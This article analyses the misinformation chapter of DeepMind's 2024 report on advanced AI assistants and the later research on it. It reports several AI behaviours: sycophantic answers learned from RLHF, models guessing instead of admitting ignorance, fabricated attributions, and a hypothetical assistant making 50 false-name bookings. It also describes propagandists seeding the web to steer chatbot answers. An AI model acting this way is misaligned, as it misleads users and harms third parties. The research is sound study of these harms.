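# Misinformation and the information ecosystem in DeepMind's report on AI assistants

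## The report and its account of the information ecosystem

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* is a report about AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf and how they could affect their users and society. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released it in April 2024. Its sixteenth chapter, "Misinformation", is about how these assistants affect what people believe and the sources they learn from. Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling, Beth Goldberg and Josh Goldstein wrote the chapter.

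In *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, Hendrix (2024) counted 57 authors and some 200 pages in the report, plus about 50 pages of citations. The authors came from DeepMind and other parts of Google, from universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Delft, and from a think tank at Georgetown. In DeepMind's announcement, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) described the report as the first systematic treatment of its subject and one of the laboratory's largest exercises in ethical foresight.

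Google had a stake in the subject. A few weeks after the report's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the company's annual product event that such assistants were core to its plans. According to Axios' *Google finds AI agents pose fresh ethical challenges*, companies were building these tools but had generally not yet deployed them.

### What counts as an assistant

The report defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent that people interact with in ordinary language and that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. To book a table for the evening, such an assistant might ask about cuisine and location, check the user's calendar, search the web and fill in the restaurant's form. A calculator or translation program, by contrast, does one job in a predetermined way.

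The definition describes what an assistant is for, not how well it performs, so it does not guarantee truthfulness. An assistant that gives false answers is malfunctioning, but it is still an assistant. The authors also kept moral requirements out of the definition so that people with different ethical views could use it.

The report uses the phrase about expectations in two senses. Where it defines the phrase, it means that an assistant should avoid surprising its user and should check before doing something the user may not foresee. In chapter 16, the same phrase describes a hazard, because a system that also matches a user's expectations about politics may give slanted or incomplete answers. The report does not comment on this change of sense. The difference matters because a person can reasonably want an assistant to book the table they expected and still bring them unexpected news.

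### Misinformation, disinformation and the ecosystem

In the chapter, "misinformation" means false information, whatever the intention behind it. "Disinformation" means spreading false or misleading information with the explicit intention of causing harm, for example through an influence operation, which is a coordinated attempt by a state or other group to sway politics. A court ruling invented by a language model is misinformation, since nobody meant to deceive, but it becomes disinformation if a propagandist circulates it to cause harm.

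The report also discusses biased or partial information, which these two terms do not cover. An assistant could mislead someone about an election using only true statements, by leaving out facts that person would dislike. This is harder to test for than plain falsehood.

Chapter 16 uses "information ecosystem" and "information environment" almost interchangeably and defines neither. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (2025) offers a usable definition, in which an ecosystem forms where people use tools to turn information into outputs that they can share. Its elements are the people, the technologies and the outputs. The couple of thousand speakers of Lakota form one, as does a country with its national media and networks. Applied to chapter 16, the term covers the people, institutions and technologies through which a society produces, finds, checks and shares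 information.

The Carnegie contributors warn that nobody can tell how a new technology has changed an ecosystem without knowing what it was like before. This warning applies to much of the chapter. Climate scientists can compare temperature and water levels over time, but researchers have yet to find equivalent measures for information. Anyone who claims that assistants are degrading the information ecosystem therefore needs a baseline, which for the most part nobody has measured.

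### What sets assistants apart

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats misinformation as a problem older than AI. Its earliest example is Octavian, who put short slogans on coins to smear Mark Antony. According to the report, the internet made misinformation cheaper and faster to spread. Anyone could publish without an editor, and social media companies built ranking algorithms that favour whatever provokes a reaction. Generative AI then made convincing text, images and voices cheap to produce, and recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each person sees, made targeting easier.

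Assistants combine these developments and add features of their own. Social media feeds select from material that other people have made, and early text generators wrote a passage on request for a person to use as they chose. An assistant talks with its user, remembers earlier conversations and adjusts to what it learns, so the user may come to treat it as a knowledgeable friend. Because the exchange is private and the wording is new each time, outsiders have little chance to notice a pattern of misleading answers. An assistant with enough autonomy can also write and publish material without a person approving each step.

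From these features the authors derive four risks:

- Users may become more susceptible to false information, because they trust the assistant's competence and stop checking what it tells them.
- Assistants that adapt to their users may give them partial or ideologically slanted answers, which entrenches existing views and damages political debate.
- Large volumes of plausible but poor content may pollute shared knowledge, until people struggle to tell which sources deserve their trust.
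- Propagandists may use assistants to manipulate opinion through covert campaigns tailored to individuals.

Chapter 16 is almost entirely about risk, but in the report's concluding chapter Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling list opportunities. They suggest that assistants could give people powerful fact-checking tools, supply context for disputed claims, encourage reflection on what people read and watch, and help them think more critically. The entry is two sentences long and cites no evidence. It deserves more space, because the features that make an assistant dangerous would also make it useful here. An assistant with information about what a person has read and believes is well placed to correct that person's mistakes, though it could also leave them uncorrected.

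### Why the authors treat this as a failure of alignment

In AI research, alignment means making an AI system act on the right goals or values. Researchers have often framed it as whether a single system does what the people instructing it intend. By that standard, a flattering answer is a success if the user wanted to hear it.

Gabriel and his co-authors reject the standard as too narrow. They describe alignment as a relationship among the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. They list six such failures, including favouring the user over society, the developer over the user, and the developer over society. They also add cases in which the user or society suffers and nobody gains.

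Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Edinburgh and another of the authors, gave Hendrix an example of the first kind. A user asks an assistant to find a quiet restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant books a table, then makes 50 more reservations under false names so that the room will be empty. This gives the user what they asked for but harms the restaurant and the other diners.

The four misinformation risks fit this scheme fairly well, though the report does not sort them by it. An assistant that tells partisans what they like to hear favours the user over society, and if the company tuned it that way to keep people talking, it favours the developer over both. An assistant that helps a propagandist also favours its user over society. Polluting shared knowledge is like ordinary pollution in that each person gets text with little effort, but everyone who later searches for something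 reliable has a harder time finding it. A false answer that harms the person who asked the question may benefit no one.

Even serving the user is complicated, because people's preferences can diverge from their interests. Gabriel told Axios that an agent might give people advice they like rather than good advice, which raises the question of how anyone knows what is good for a person.

The account then depends on the meaning of "disproportionately", which the report wants societies to settle through principles that emerge from a fair public process. This is the weakest part of the account when applied to misinformation, because citizens disagree about what is true and who should decide. A developer that sets out to protect society from its users' opinions could end up with an assistant that lectures or censors them. The report allows for this danger by including, among its six failures, an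 assistant that favours society at the user's expense by unduly limiting the user's freedom for a collective goal. It does not specify which limits on political speech would be undue.

The report also criticises a popular rule of thumb, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In the version it discusses, honesty matters because it makes a system more useful and prevents harm, whereas the report suggests that truth may matter for its own sake. In *A Matter of Principle?*, a later talk on alignment as the fair treatment of claims, Gabriel (2025) made the related criticism that this rule gives too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties in many domains.

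In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026), another co-author of the report, points out that developers choose every feature of an assistant and can revise it. Aligning the assistant's behaviour with the user's interests at a given moment leaves those choices unexamined. Lange would hold developers to the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that trustees owe to the people they act for. A company could breach these duties even if no user is harmed. The proposal is directly relevant to misinformation because Lange sees a conflict of loyalty wherever engagement or satisfaction metrics shape an assistant's training.

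### The method and its limits

The report calls its approach "sociotechnical speculative ethics". The analysis is speculative because it deals with technologies that often do not exist yet, and sociotechnical because it covers the technology, the way people interact with it, and the institutions around both. The report defends the speculation on the grounds that by the time anyone knows for certain how assistants affect society, it will probably be too late to intervene effectively.

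The authors acknowledge that their report cannot anticipate every consequence and that it reflects the moment in which it was written. They were mostly subject experts practising foresight, so they expect blind spots. They name two remedies that they had not fully used: involving the people whom assistants will affect, and running experiments, which could clarify what they call "empirical conjectures".

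Much of chapter 16 is about what assistants "may" or "could" do, and it draws largely on research into social media, the psychology of belief and early language models. For instance, the argument that an assistant could gradually nudge a voter towards a viewpoint relies on reviews from 2012 and 2022 of what happens when people meet the same false claim repeatedly. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on analogy. The report's chapter on evaluation acknowledges that researchers still had to find workable measures of misinformation in a model's answers, in its interactions with users and in society at large.

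The assistants that the report speculated about now exist. In 2026 Lange described people returning to them over weeks and months for advice, learning and companionship. In March of that year Marchal, Gabriel and others came back to the subject in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which treats AI systems as agents that can pursue knowledge on their own and shape what a society knows. Unlike chapter 16, the paper gives the benefits about as much space as the dangers.

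### A disputed starting point

The chapter concedes that scholars disagree about how common misinformation is on social media, and that some think its prevalence has been exaggerated. It also concedes that research has not settled whether and how online misinformation shapes political beliefs, or whether its effects differ from those of older media. Elsewhere it cites studies in which recommendation algorithms strongly influenced what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political beliefs. A footnote adds that there is little evidence that online political advertising changes how people vote.

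Yet the report also cites "compelling evidence" that misinformation helped to fuel violence in India and racial hatred in Myanmar, and that it discredited public health sources during the Covid-19 pandemic, resulting in millions of preventable deaths. The claim about violence can be consistent with the admission that researchers have not established how much online misinformation changes what people believe about politics, because a false rumour may leave most of a population unmoved and still get people killed in one town. That seems to have happened in India, where the report connects WhatsApp rumours about child kidnappers with the lynching of 29 people. The claim about millions of deaths is harder to reconcile with the admission, because it implies large effects across whole populations.

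The argument continues. *Information Ecosystems and Troubled Democracy* (2025), a global synthesis of research by the International Observatory on Information and Democracy, treats democracy's troubles as beyond dispute but describes the role of information ecosystems in them as controversial.

It is hard to say how far this weakens the case about assistants. If false posts in a feed seldom change anyone's politics, worries about social media do not automatically apply to assistants. But the chapter's argument depends on an assistant's ability to answer questions, remember a user's doubts and gain that user's trust over months, none of which a feed can do. Evidence about feeds, whether weak effects or alarming stories, is therefore a poor guide to whether assistants are harmless or dangerous, and studies of people using assistants are a better one.

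## How assistants can mislead the person who uses them

The first risk in Chapter 16 is that an assistant seems competent and becomes familiar, so its user stops checking the answers, misses a wrong one and may then pass it on. *Misinformation* (Marchal, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) starts from research showing that people more readily believe sources they trust, such as friends and relatives, and that they tend to see autonomous AI systems as competent. It predicts that personalised assistants will benefit from both tendencies. It calls the result competence trust, which is the user's belief that the assistant can do a task well, as distinct from the belief that it acts in the user's interest. Competence trust is often justified, which makes the occasional error hard to catch.

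Language models can "hallucinate", producing statements that are plausible but false. The chapter raises the concern that users who don't know this cannot tell which answers to check. For example, someone who has had a year of good answers about recipes, train times and tax forms might ask an assistant what identification they need to vote. If the assistant gives an outdated rule as fluently as it gave the earlier answers, the user might forward it to relatives without checking it.

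### Why a more accurate assistant can leave more false beliefs

The number of false beliefs that a person picks up in this way depends on three things:

false beliefs = questions asked × error rate × chance that the user accepts a wrong answer

A more accurate assistant can still leave a person with more false beliefs if the person asks it more questions and accepts its answers more readily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person asks an assistant 100 questions, it gets 10% of them wrong, and the person accepts 80% of the wrong answers. That leaves 100 × 10% × 80% = 8 false beliefs. A better model then halves the error rate to 5%. Because it is better, the person asks it 200 questions and accepts 95% of its wrong answers, which leaves 200 × 5% × 95% = 9.5 false beliefs. Use and acceptance together have grown by a factor of about 2.4, so the error rate would have to fall below about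 4.2% for the person to end up with fewer false beliefs than at the start.

The same person has also received 190 correct answers instead of 90, and the net effect depends on where they would otherwise have asked the extra hundred questions. If they would have asked on a web forum that is wrong 15% of the time, and believed 80% of its errors, switching to the assistant prevents 12 false beliefs and creates fewer than five. If they would have asked a good reference librarian, the switch is probably a loss. Any existing false beliefs that the assistant corrects also count in its favour. The formula weights all errors equally, though a wrong film release date matters far less than a wrong dose of medicine.

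### How readily people accept wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied acceptance of advice in four experiments. Working alone, participants answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would still follow the adviser. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

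In the third experiment, the AI adviser always argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among students who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the adviser had been right in the earlier conversations, compared with 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feedback therefore let people discount an adviser that had been wrong before. It also seems to have made them more vulnerable to the errors of one that had been right, which is how acceptance rose in the invented example above.

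People resisted much less when they were unsure. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback and ended on the question each student had felt least certain about, about nine in ten adopted the adviser's answer regardless of the adviser's record. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that AI advisers arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over those arguing for a falsehood when participants were 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. This leaves ordinary users vulnerable, because they mostly ask about things they do not know.

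In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, many of whom had got the questions wrong themselves, so the result does not show that people trust an assistant over their doctor. Reliance on the AI was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. Chapter 16 describes trust that grows as an assistant becomes a virtual friend, but this evidence suggests that most of the risk is already present in the first conversation. Participants had only five short chats in one sitting, so the experiment cannot show whether months of companionship would add to that risk.

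Noticing errors was not enough to protect people either. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them sided with it on the last question.

These acceptance rates are probably higher than those in daily life. The researchers told the models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, to argue as persuasively as they could and allowed them to say false things, whereas an ordinary assistant makes mistakes by accident and sometimes expresses doubt. Three of the experiments used students at one American university. Participants earned no money for being right and could not look anything up, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. The finding about feedback may apply to daily life better than the percentages do. A person who asks for career or dietary advice may wait years to learn whether it was good, and many questions about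 history or politics are never settled.

### How often the answers are wrong

The largest test of assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. Broadcasters in 18 countries, 22 in all, put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. In the main set of 2,709, they found at least one significant problem in 45%, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

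Much of the 45% comes from citations that were missing or did not support the claim, so it is not a rate of false answers. Gemini raised the average, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence. The 20% is closer to the error rate in the formula, though it too depends on the question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

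Broadcasters have a stake in how technology companies use their work, and their own journalists graded the answers in this test. They still reported progress. In the BBC's share of the test, the proportion of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The assistants also refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3%. Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

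The broadcasters collected these answers in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models several times. When it published the results, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis tests the factual knowledge of newer models with AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test measures the share where the model guessed instead of saying it did not know. In results the firm published in October and November 2026, this share ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models.

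These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. A model that answers 90 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 60% of the other ten gives six false answers, and so does a weaker model that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other 60. The guessing rate still matters because a user who is told "I don't know" will look elsewhere, while a guess looks just like a correct answer.

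### Answers that agree with the user

Chapter 16's second risk starts with the way companies train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce answers of the kind that human raters prefer. If raters like agreement, the model learns to agree, even at the expense of accuracy, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Personalisation gives such a model more to agree with, because it can adapt its answers to what it knows or infers about the user's views. The chapter's authors fear that people will become surer of what they already believe and more resistant to correction. (If many people do so in different directions, shared knowledge suffers as well.)

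Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a sycophantic assistant could mislead even a perfectly rational user. Say the user tells the assistant that they favour a hypothesis h\*. A neutral source would supply evidence d drawn from how the world actually works, but a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h\*), supplying the evidence one would expect if h\* were true. The user treats this evidence as neutral and updates as usual, with p(h | d) proportional to p(d | h) × p(h). If users favour hypotheses in proportion to their plausibility, their average belief is the same after the exchange as before, so as a group they learn nothing. But each individual keeps receiving evidence that fits h\* and becomes more confident in it.

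The two psychologists tested the idea on 557 people with an old puzzle, in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Most people think of something too narrow, such as "goes up by two", when here the rule was "all even". An assistant that offers 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm the narrow guess, while 2, 8, 14 would show that the rule is broader. Of the people who talked to default GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, about the same as with a deliberately sycophantic version that the researchers told to confirm each guess. When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% found it. Default GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as the sycophantic version did. The researchers told the sycophantic version to use only examples that obeyed the true rule, so it could mislead people without giving them a false example.

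Similar effects appear in politics. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while conversations with chatbots that challenged them made their views less so. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts drove the change in attitudes, while their validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A developer could therefore remove the validation without removing the one-sided facts that shift people's views.

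*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions in personal matters 49% more often than humans did. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a dispute and repair it.

Most of these experiments compare a sycophantic chatbot with a blunter one, not with having no chatbot at all. The evidence on that second comparison is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a range of 30 tasks, from investing money to judging public policies. They asked which way each person was leaning, then let some of them consult an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer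 together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers slightly more accurate where a correct answer existed. A version instructed to be more sycophantic lost much of this benefit but still did not push people's choices further apart than having no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would push people's choices further apart.

The economists argue that even a flattering answer contains facts and objections that the user had not considered. This helps to reconcile their result with the number puzzle, where participants had almost no evidence except the examples the assistant chose. They also point out that standard models, unlike deliberately sycophantic ones, had no effect on political attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. Sycophancy does seem to distort judgement, but an ordinary assistant may still do more good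 than harm when it provides new information. The danger is greatest for a user who relies on the assistant for all the evidence on a question and has already revealed the answer they hope for.

### Conversations that change minds

An assistant can help people a lot by disagreeing with them. In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a language model lastingly lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, cite this as a parallel to their results. They had 1,000 people in Britain discuss topics such as taxes on the rich with a version of GPT-5 that took one side. People trusted the model more and thought it more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinion more when it didn't.

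Developers therefore face an awkward choice between behaviour that wins users' trust and behaviour that corrects their mistakes. A persuasive assistant will not necessarily make users' beliefs more accurate, since the models in experiments by Jones and colleagues were about as good at talking unsure people into errors as out of them. The effect depends largely on whether an assistant has its facts right and whether it will contradict a user who has not asked for correction.

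Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second of these conditions in *HumanAgencyBench*. They sent 25 models dense paragraphs of information, each with one hidden false claim and no request, and scored whether the models pointed out the error. This was one of six behaviours that they regard as supporting people's control over their own lives, and they found only low to moderate support across the six. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and other language models simulated the users.

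### Giving up one's own judgement

An assistant can also weaken a user's epistemic autonomy, the ability to form, check and revise beliefs by one's own judgement, even when all its answers are correct. Someone who holds only true beliefs may have little of this autonomy left if they took them all on an assistant's word. Chapter 16 describes how such deference could grow. A user might first ask an assistant that knows their politics to find reliable election information, then let it guide their choices, and finally let it vote for them, even when that goes against their own interests or society's. In the extreme case, according to the chapter, citizens would lose civic competence and become less willing and able to debate or take part in public life.

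In their 2026 paper, Marchal and colleagues observe that nobody can master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. Such deference is reasonable if people can tell when their trust is misplaced. The experiments on feedback suggest that they mostly cannot unless someone shows them the right answer, and the choice of a candidate has no right answer to show. Deference is therefore riskiest in politics, the area of concern in chapter 16.

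Assistants may somewhat resist making decisions for users. When Sturgeon and colleagues first had simulated users ask models to make a major life decision for them, the models consistently left the decision to the user. To make the test informative, the researchers had to add reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. A user under real stress might give the same reasons.

Marchal and colleagues (2026) also warn of a slower danger, which they call cognitive deskilling. People who hand their thinking to a machine may get worse at it, as they might at mental arithmetic. They believe proactive assistants could make this worse than today's chatbots do. If an assistant solves problems before its user has put them into words, the user gets less practice at noticing gaps in their own knowledge and asking good questions. It might also take the shortest route to every answer, so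 that users miss the chance discoveries people make while searching. But Marchal and colleagues think an assistant could also have the opposite effect, by making users reflect, pointing out their blind spots and helping a patient to question a doctor's advice.

There is little evidence that using an assistant causes a lasting loss of skill. Batista and Griffiths come close with a number puzzle in which people reasoned badly while an assistant gave them examples. But the median participant finished in under six minutes, and nobody tested whether they reasoned any worse the next day. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to test people's unaided reasoning before and after months of use and compare them with a similar group that hadn't used an assistant.

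## How assistants can change the information everyone shares

Assistants may also affect people who never use them, by changing what others publish and which sources find an audience. In Chapter 16, Marchal and colleagues warn of two such effects. One is epistemic fragmentation, a breakdown of shared knowledge in which groups hold conflicting pictures of reality and do not engage with each other's. The other is homogenisation, a fall in the overall variety of information and ideas that people come across. These warnings seem to contradict each other, because people would be drifting apart while their reading became more alike.

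### Less variety and more division

Both can happen at once, because the variety in what a population reads has two parts. Suppose researchers score every article that people read on a scale from left-wing to right-wing and use the variance of the scores as their measure of variety. Then:

total variety = differences between users + variety within each user's reading

In an invented example, differences between users start at 0.1 and variety within each user's reading starts at 0.9, for a total of 1.0. Everyone then switches to a personalised assistant that gives each person a narrow selection suited to their views. Differences between users rise to 0.2, and variety within each user's reading falls to 0.3. The total has halved to 0.5, which is homogenisation, but the share of it that comes from differences between users has risen from 10% to 40%, which is fragmentation.

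If these users form two political camps of equal size, the gap between the camps' average articles grows from 0.63 to 0.89, and the spread (standard deviation) of one person's reading shrinks from 0.95 to 0.55. People who used to come across the other camp's typical articles quite often now seldom do.

Homogenisation is easiest to measure by counting how often assistants rely on the same source. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by The Washington Post on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. ChatGPT cited one website, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man runs the site and built it with AI. Anthropic's Claude at first tended to cite voter guides from nonprofit organisations but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. States United's *AI and Elections*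 examined AI answers to voters' questions and found that Wikipedia accounted for 12.3% of 3,481 links.

The number of sources is only a rough guide to the variety of ideas, because ten websites may repeat the same press release and one Wikipedia article may set out four opposing views.

There is also some evidence that assistants differ in their political bias. Forum AI, a start-up that assesses models on contested subjects, put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). These differences would divide users if they chose an assistant to match their politics. To find out whether that is happening, researchers would have to track what the same people read over months, with and without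 an assistant. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect of algorithmic curation on cultural diversity among the field's open questions.

### How poor content spoils a shared resource

The third risk in Chapter 16 is pollution of the information ecosystem. When an assistant can write and publish a plausible page for almost no money, even a page with few readers is worth publishing, so low-quality pages multiply, and readers still need time to check them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the pages on a subject are reliable. A reader who checks pages one by one must check 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 on average to find a reliable one. If poor pages multiply until only 40% are reliable, the average rises to 2.5, even though the number of reliable pages hasn't changed.

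Some readers will skip the extra work and believe more falsehoods. Others will start to doubt everything, which can leave them worse off. If 90 of 100 claims are true, a reader who can't tell which ones and rejects half at random will reject about 45 true claims along with five false ones. General doubt also helps liars, who can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) left people uncertain and lowered their trust in news.

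The damage can continue after a page's first readers have seen it. The chapter uses the term "digital knowledge commons" for web resources that anyone can use, such as public data repositories. Later readers search these resources, developers train models on them, and assistants draw on them for answers. An error that one assistant publishes could therefore become another assistant's source later, when the context that would have helped a fact-checker may be gone.

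Marchal et al. (2026) cite an estimate that about 9% of US news articles are partly or wholly AI-generated (Russell et al., 2025). This figure includes articles that editors have checked as well as articles that nobody has, so it doesn't measure how much AI has polluted the news. For example, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives useful figures and discloses how its publisher made it, crediting an AI writer as its author and a journalist as its editor.

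Other publishers have no interest in accuracy. A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or roughly 10,000 a day, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, believes the network aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than to persuade readers directly.

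### Data voids

That aim is easiest to achieve in a data void, a subject on which little or no reliable information is available online, so a query returns whatever exists. Data voids were a problem for search engines first, but a search engine shows a list of websites, and a reader may notice that they look odd or that there are only two. An assistant turns the same two websites into a fluent paragraph that looks like all its other answers.

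Small elections have many data voids. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic facts about him and left out his focus on small businesses. He openly published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbots' answers changed to match, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

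Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, investigated sites of unknown origin for NPR, the American public radio broadcaster. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as local news, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), the Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race, within a larger network of 37. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

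This can mislead voters even if nothing on the Beacon is false, because they get one campaign's case in the form of independent reporting. But a void does not make that outcome inevitable, because Google's products drew on the same web and, as Huo reports, avoided promoting the sites.

Researchers disagree about how far propagandists have succeeded with the same method. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study from the following month, found that chatbots supported a false claim in only 5% of responses (21 of 416). The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, using four copies of each in Manchester and four in Bern. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 responses, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. All 34 came from narrowly worded questions rather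 than questions about famous falsehoods that news organisations had already debunked.

The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain the citations better than "grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web with falsehoods for models to absorb. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But their results do not fully separate the two explanations, because a propagandist who publishes a hundred articles on an invented laboratory in Armenia creates a subject that no reputable journalist has covered and fills that gap with falsehoods. The researchers acknowledge that people can create such gaps on purpose.

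Publishing good information where little exists seems to help models reject false claims. Abu-Fadel reports that in research led by Morgan Wack at the University of Zurich, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are more prominent and easier to disprove, so their articles may not account for the whole difference.

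### Publishers, search and the NPR test

Journalists fill many of these gaps, and assistants could make their work harder to fund. Chapter 16 warns that a large volume of AI-generated content could complicate journalists' standing and leave people reliant on assistants for information. It does not examine how publishers are affected when people read an assistant's answer instead of following a link.

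A link sends a reader to the publisher, who can show ads or sell a subscription. An assistant's answer based on the same article may leave the reader with no reason to visit. Even a modest loss of visits can end a kind of reporting, because the reporting still costs the same. Suppose a local newspaper earns $50,000 a year from readers who arrive through search, and pays $45,000 for a reporter who covers the council. If a fifth of those readers stop clicking, that income falls to $40,000, which no longer covers the reporter. If the paper then drops its council coverage, it leaves a data void for something like the Kalamazoo Beacon to fill, and assistants lose a source their answers depended on.

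Links in the answers could make up part of the loss, but assistants distribute them unevenly. Abu-Fadel mentions one study in which chatbots' citations were concentrated on a fairly small group of British publishers, and another in which Copilot often left out Australia's regional outlets.

AI summaries above search results reach many more people than chatbots do, at least during elections. A September 2026 survey found that 4% of respondents had used a chatbot for election information in the past month, while almost 40% had come across such information in Google's AI summaries (Oremus, 2026, in *现在，我们甚至要争取AI的选票了*, the Chinese translation of an article from *The Atlantic*). More people may have intended to ask a chatbot. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a poll of 1,892 people in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from one.

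Oremus describes a case in which a Google AI summary recommended a donation page with the name and photograph of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. According to the small print, the money went to a different Democrat, in Colorado. The page misled at least three people, who gave a total of $1,011.

Assistants could still be better than what they replace. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) directly compares chatbots with search engines. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that China, Iran and Russia, or actors aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

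| Tool | Responses | No challenge to the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| Four search engines, first page of links | 120 | 18 (15%) |

The chatbots fully debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Nearly a fifth of their answers fell into a middle category that NPR called muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and its caveat that it could not confirm the numbers came only in the sixth paragraph.

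AI summaries did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links, though they still debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. Errors in summaries matter because summaries have a larger audience than chatbots, and people see them without having chosen to ask an AI.

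The scoring was, if anything, lenient towards the search engines. A page of links passed if it had one relevant result that did not simply repeat the falsehood, even if a hurried reader would have clicked on something else. But one of the four engines was the Russian engine Yandex, which may have raised their overall failure rate. Google correctly objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, but data voids occur on rare questions.

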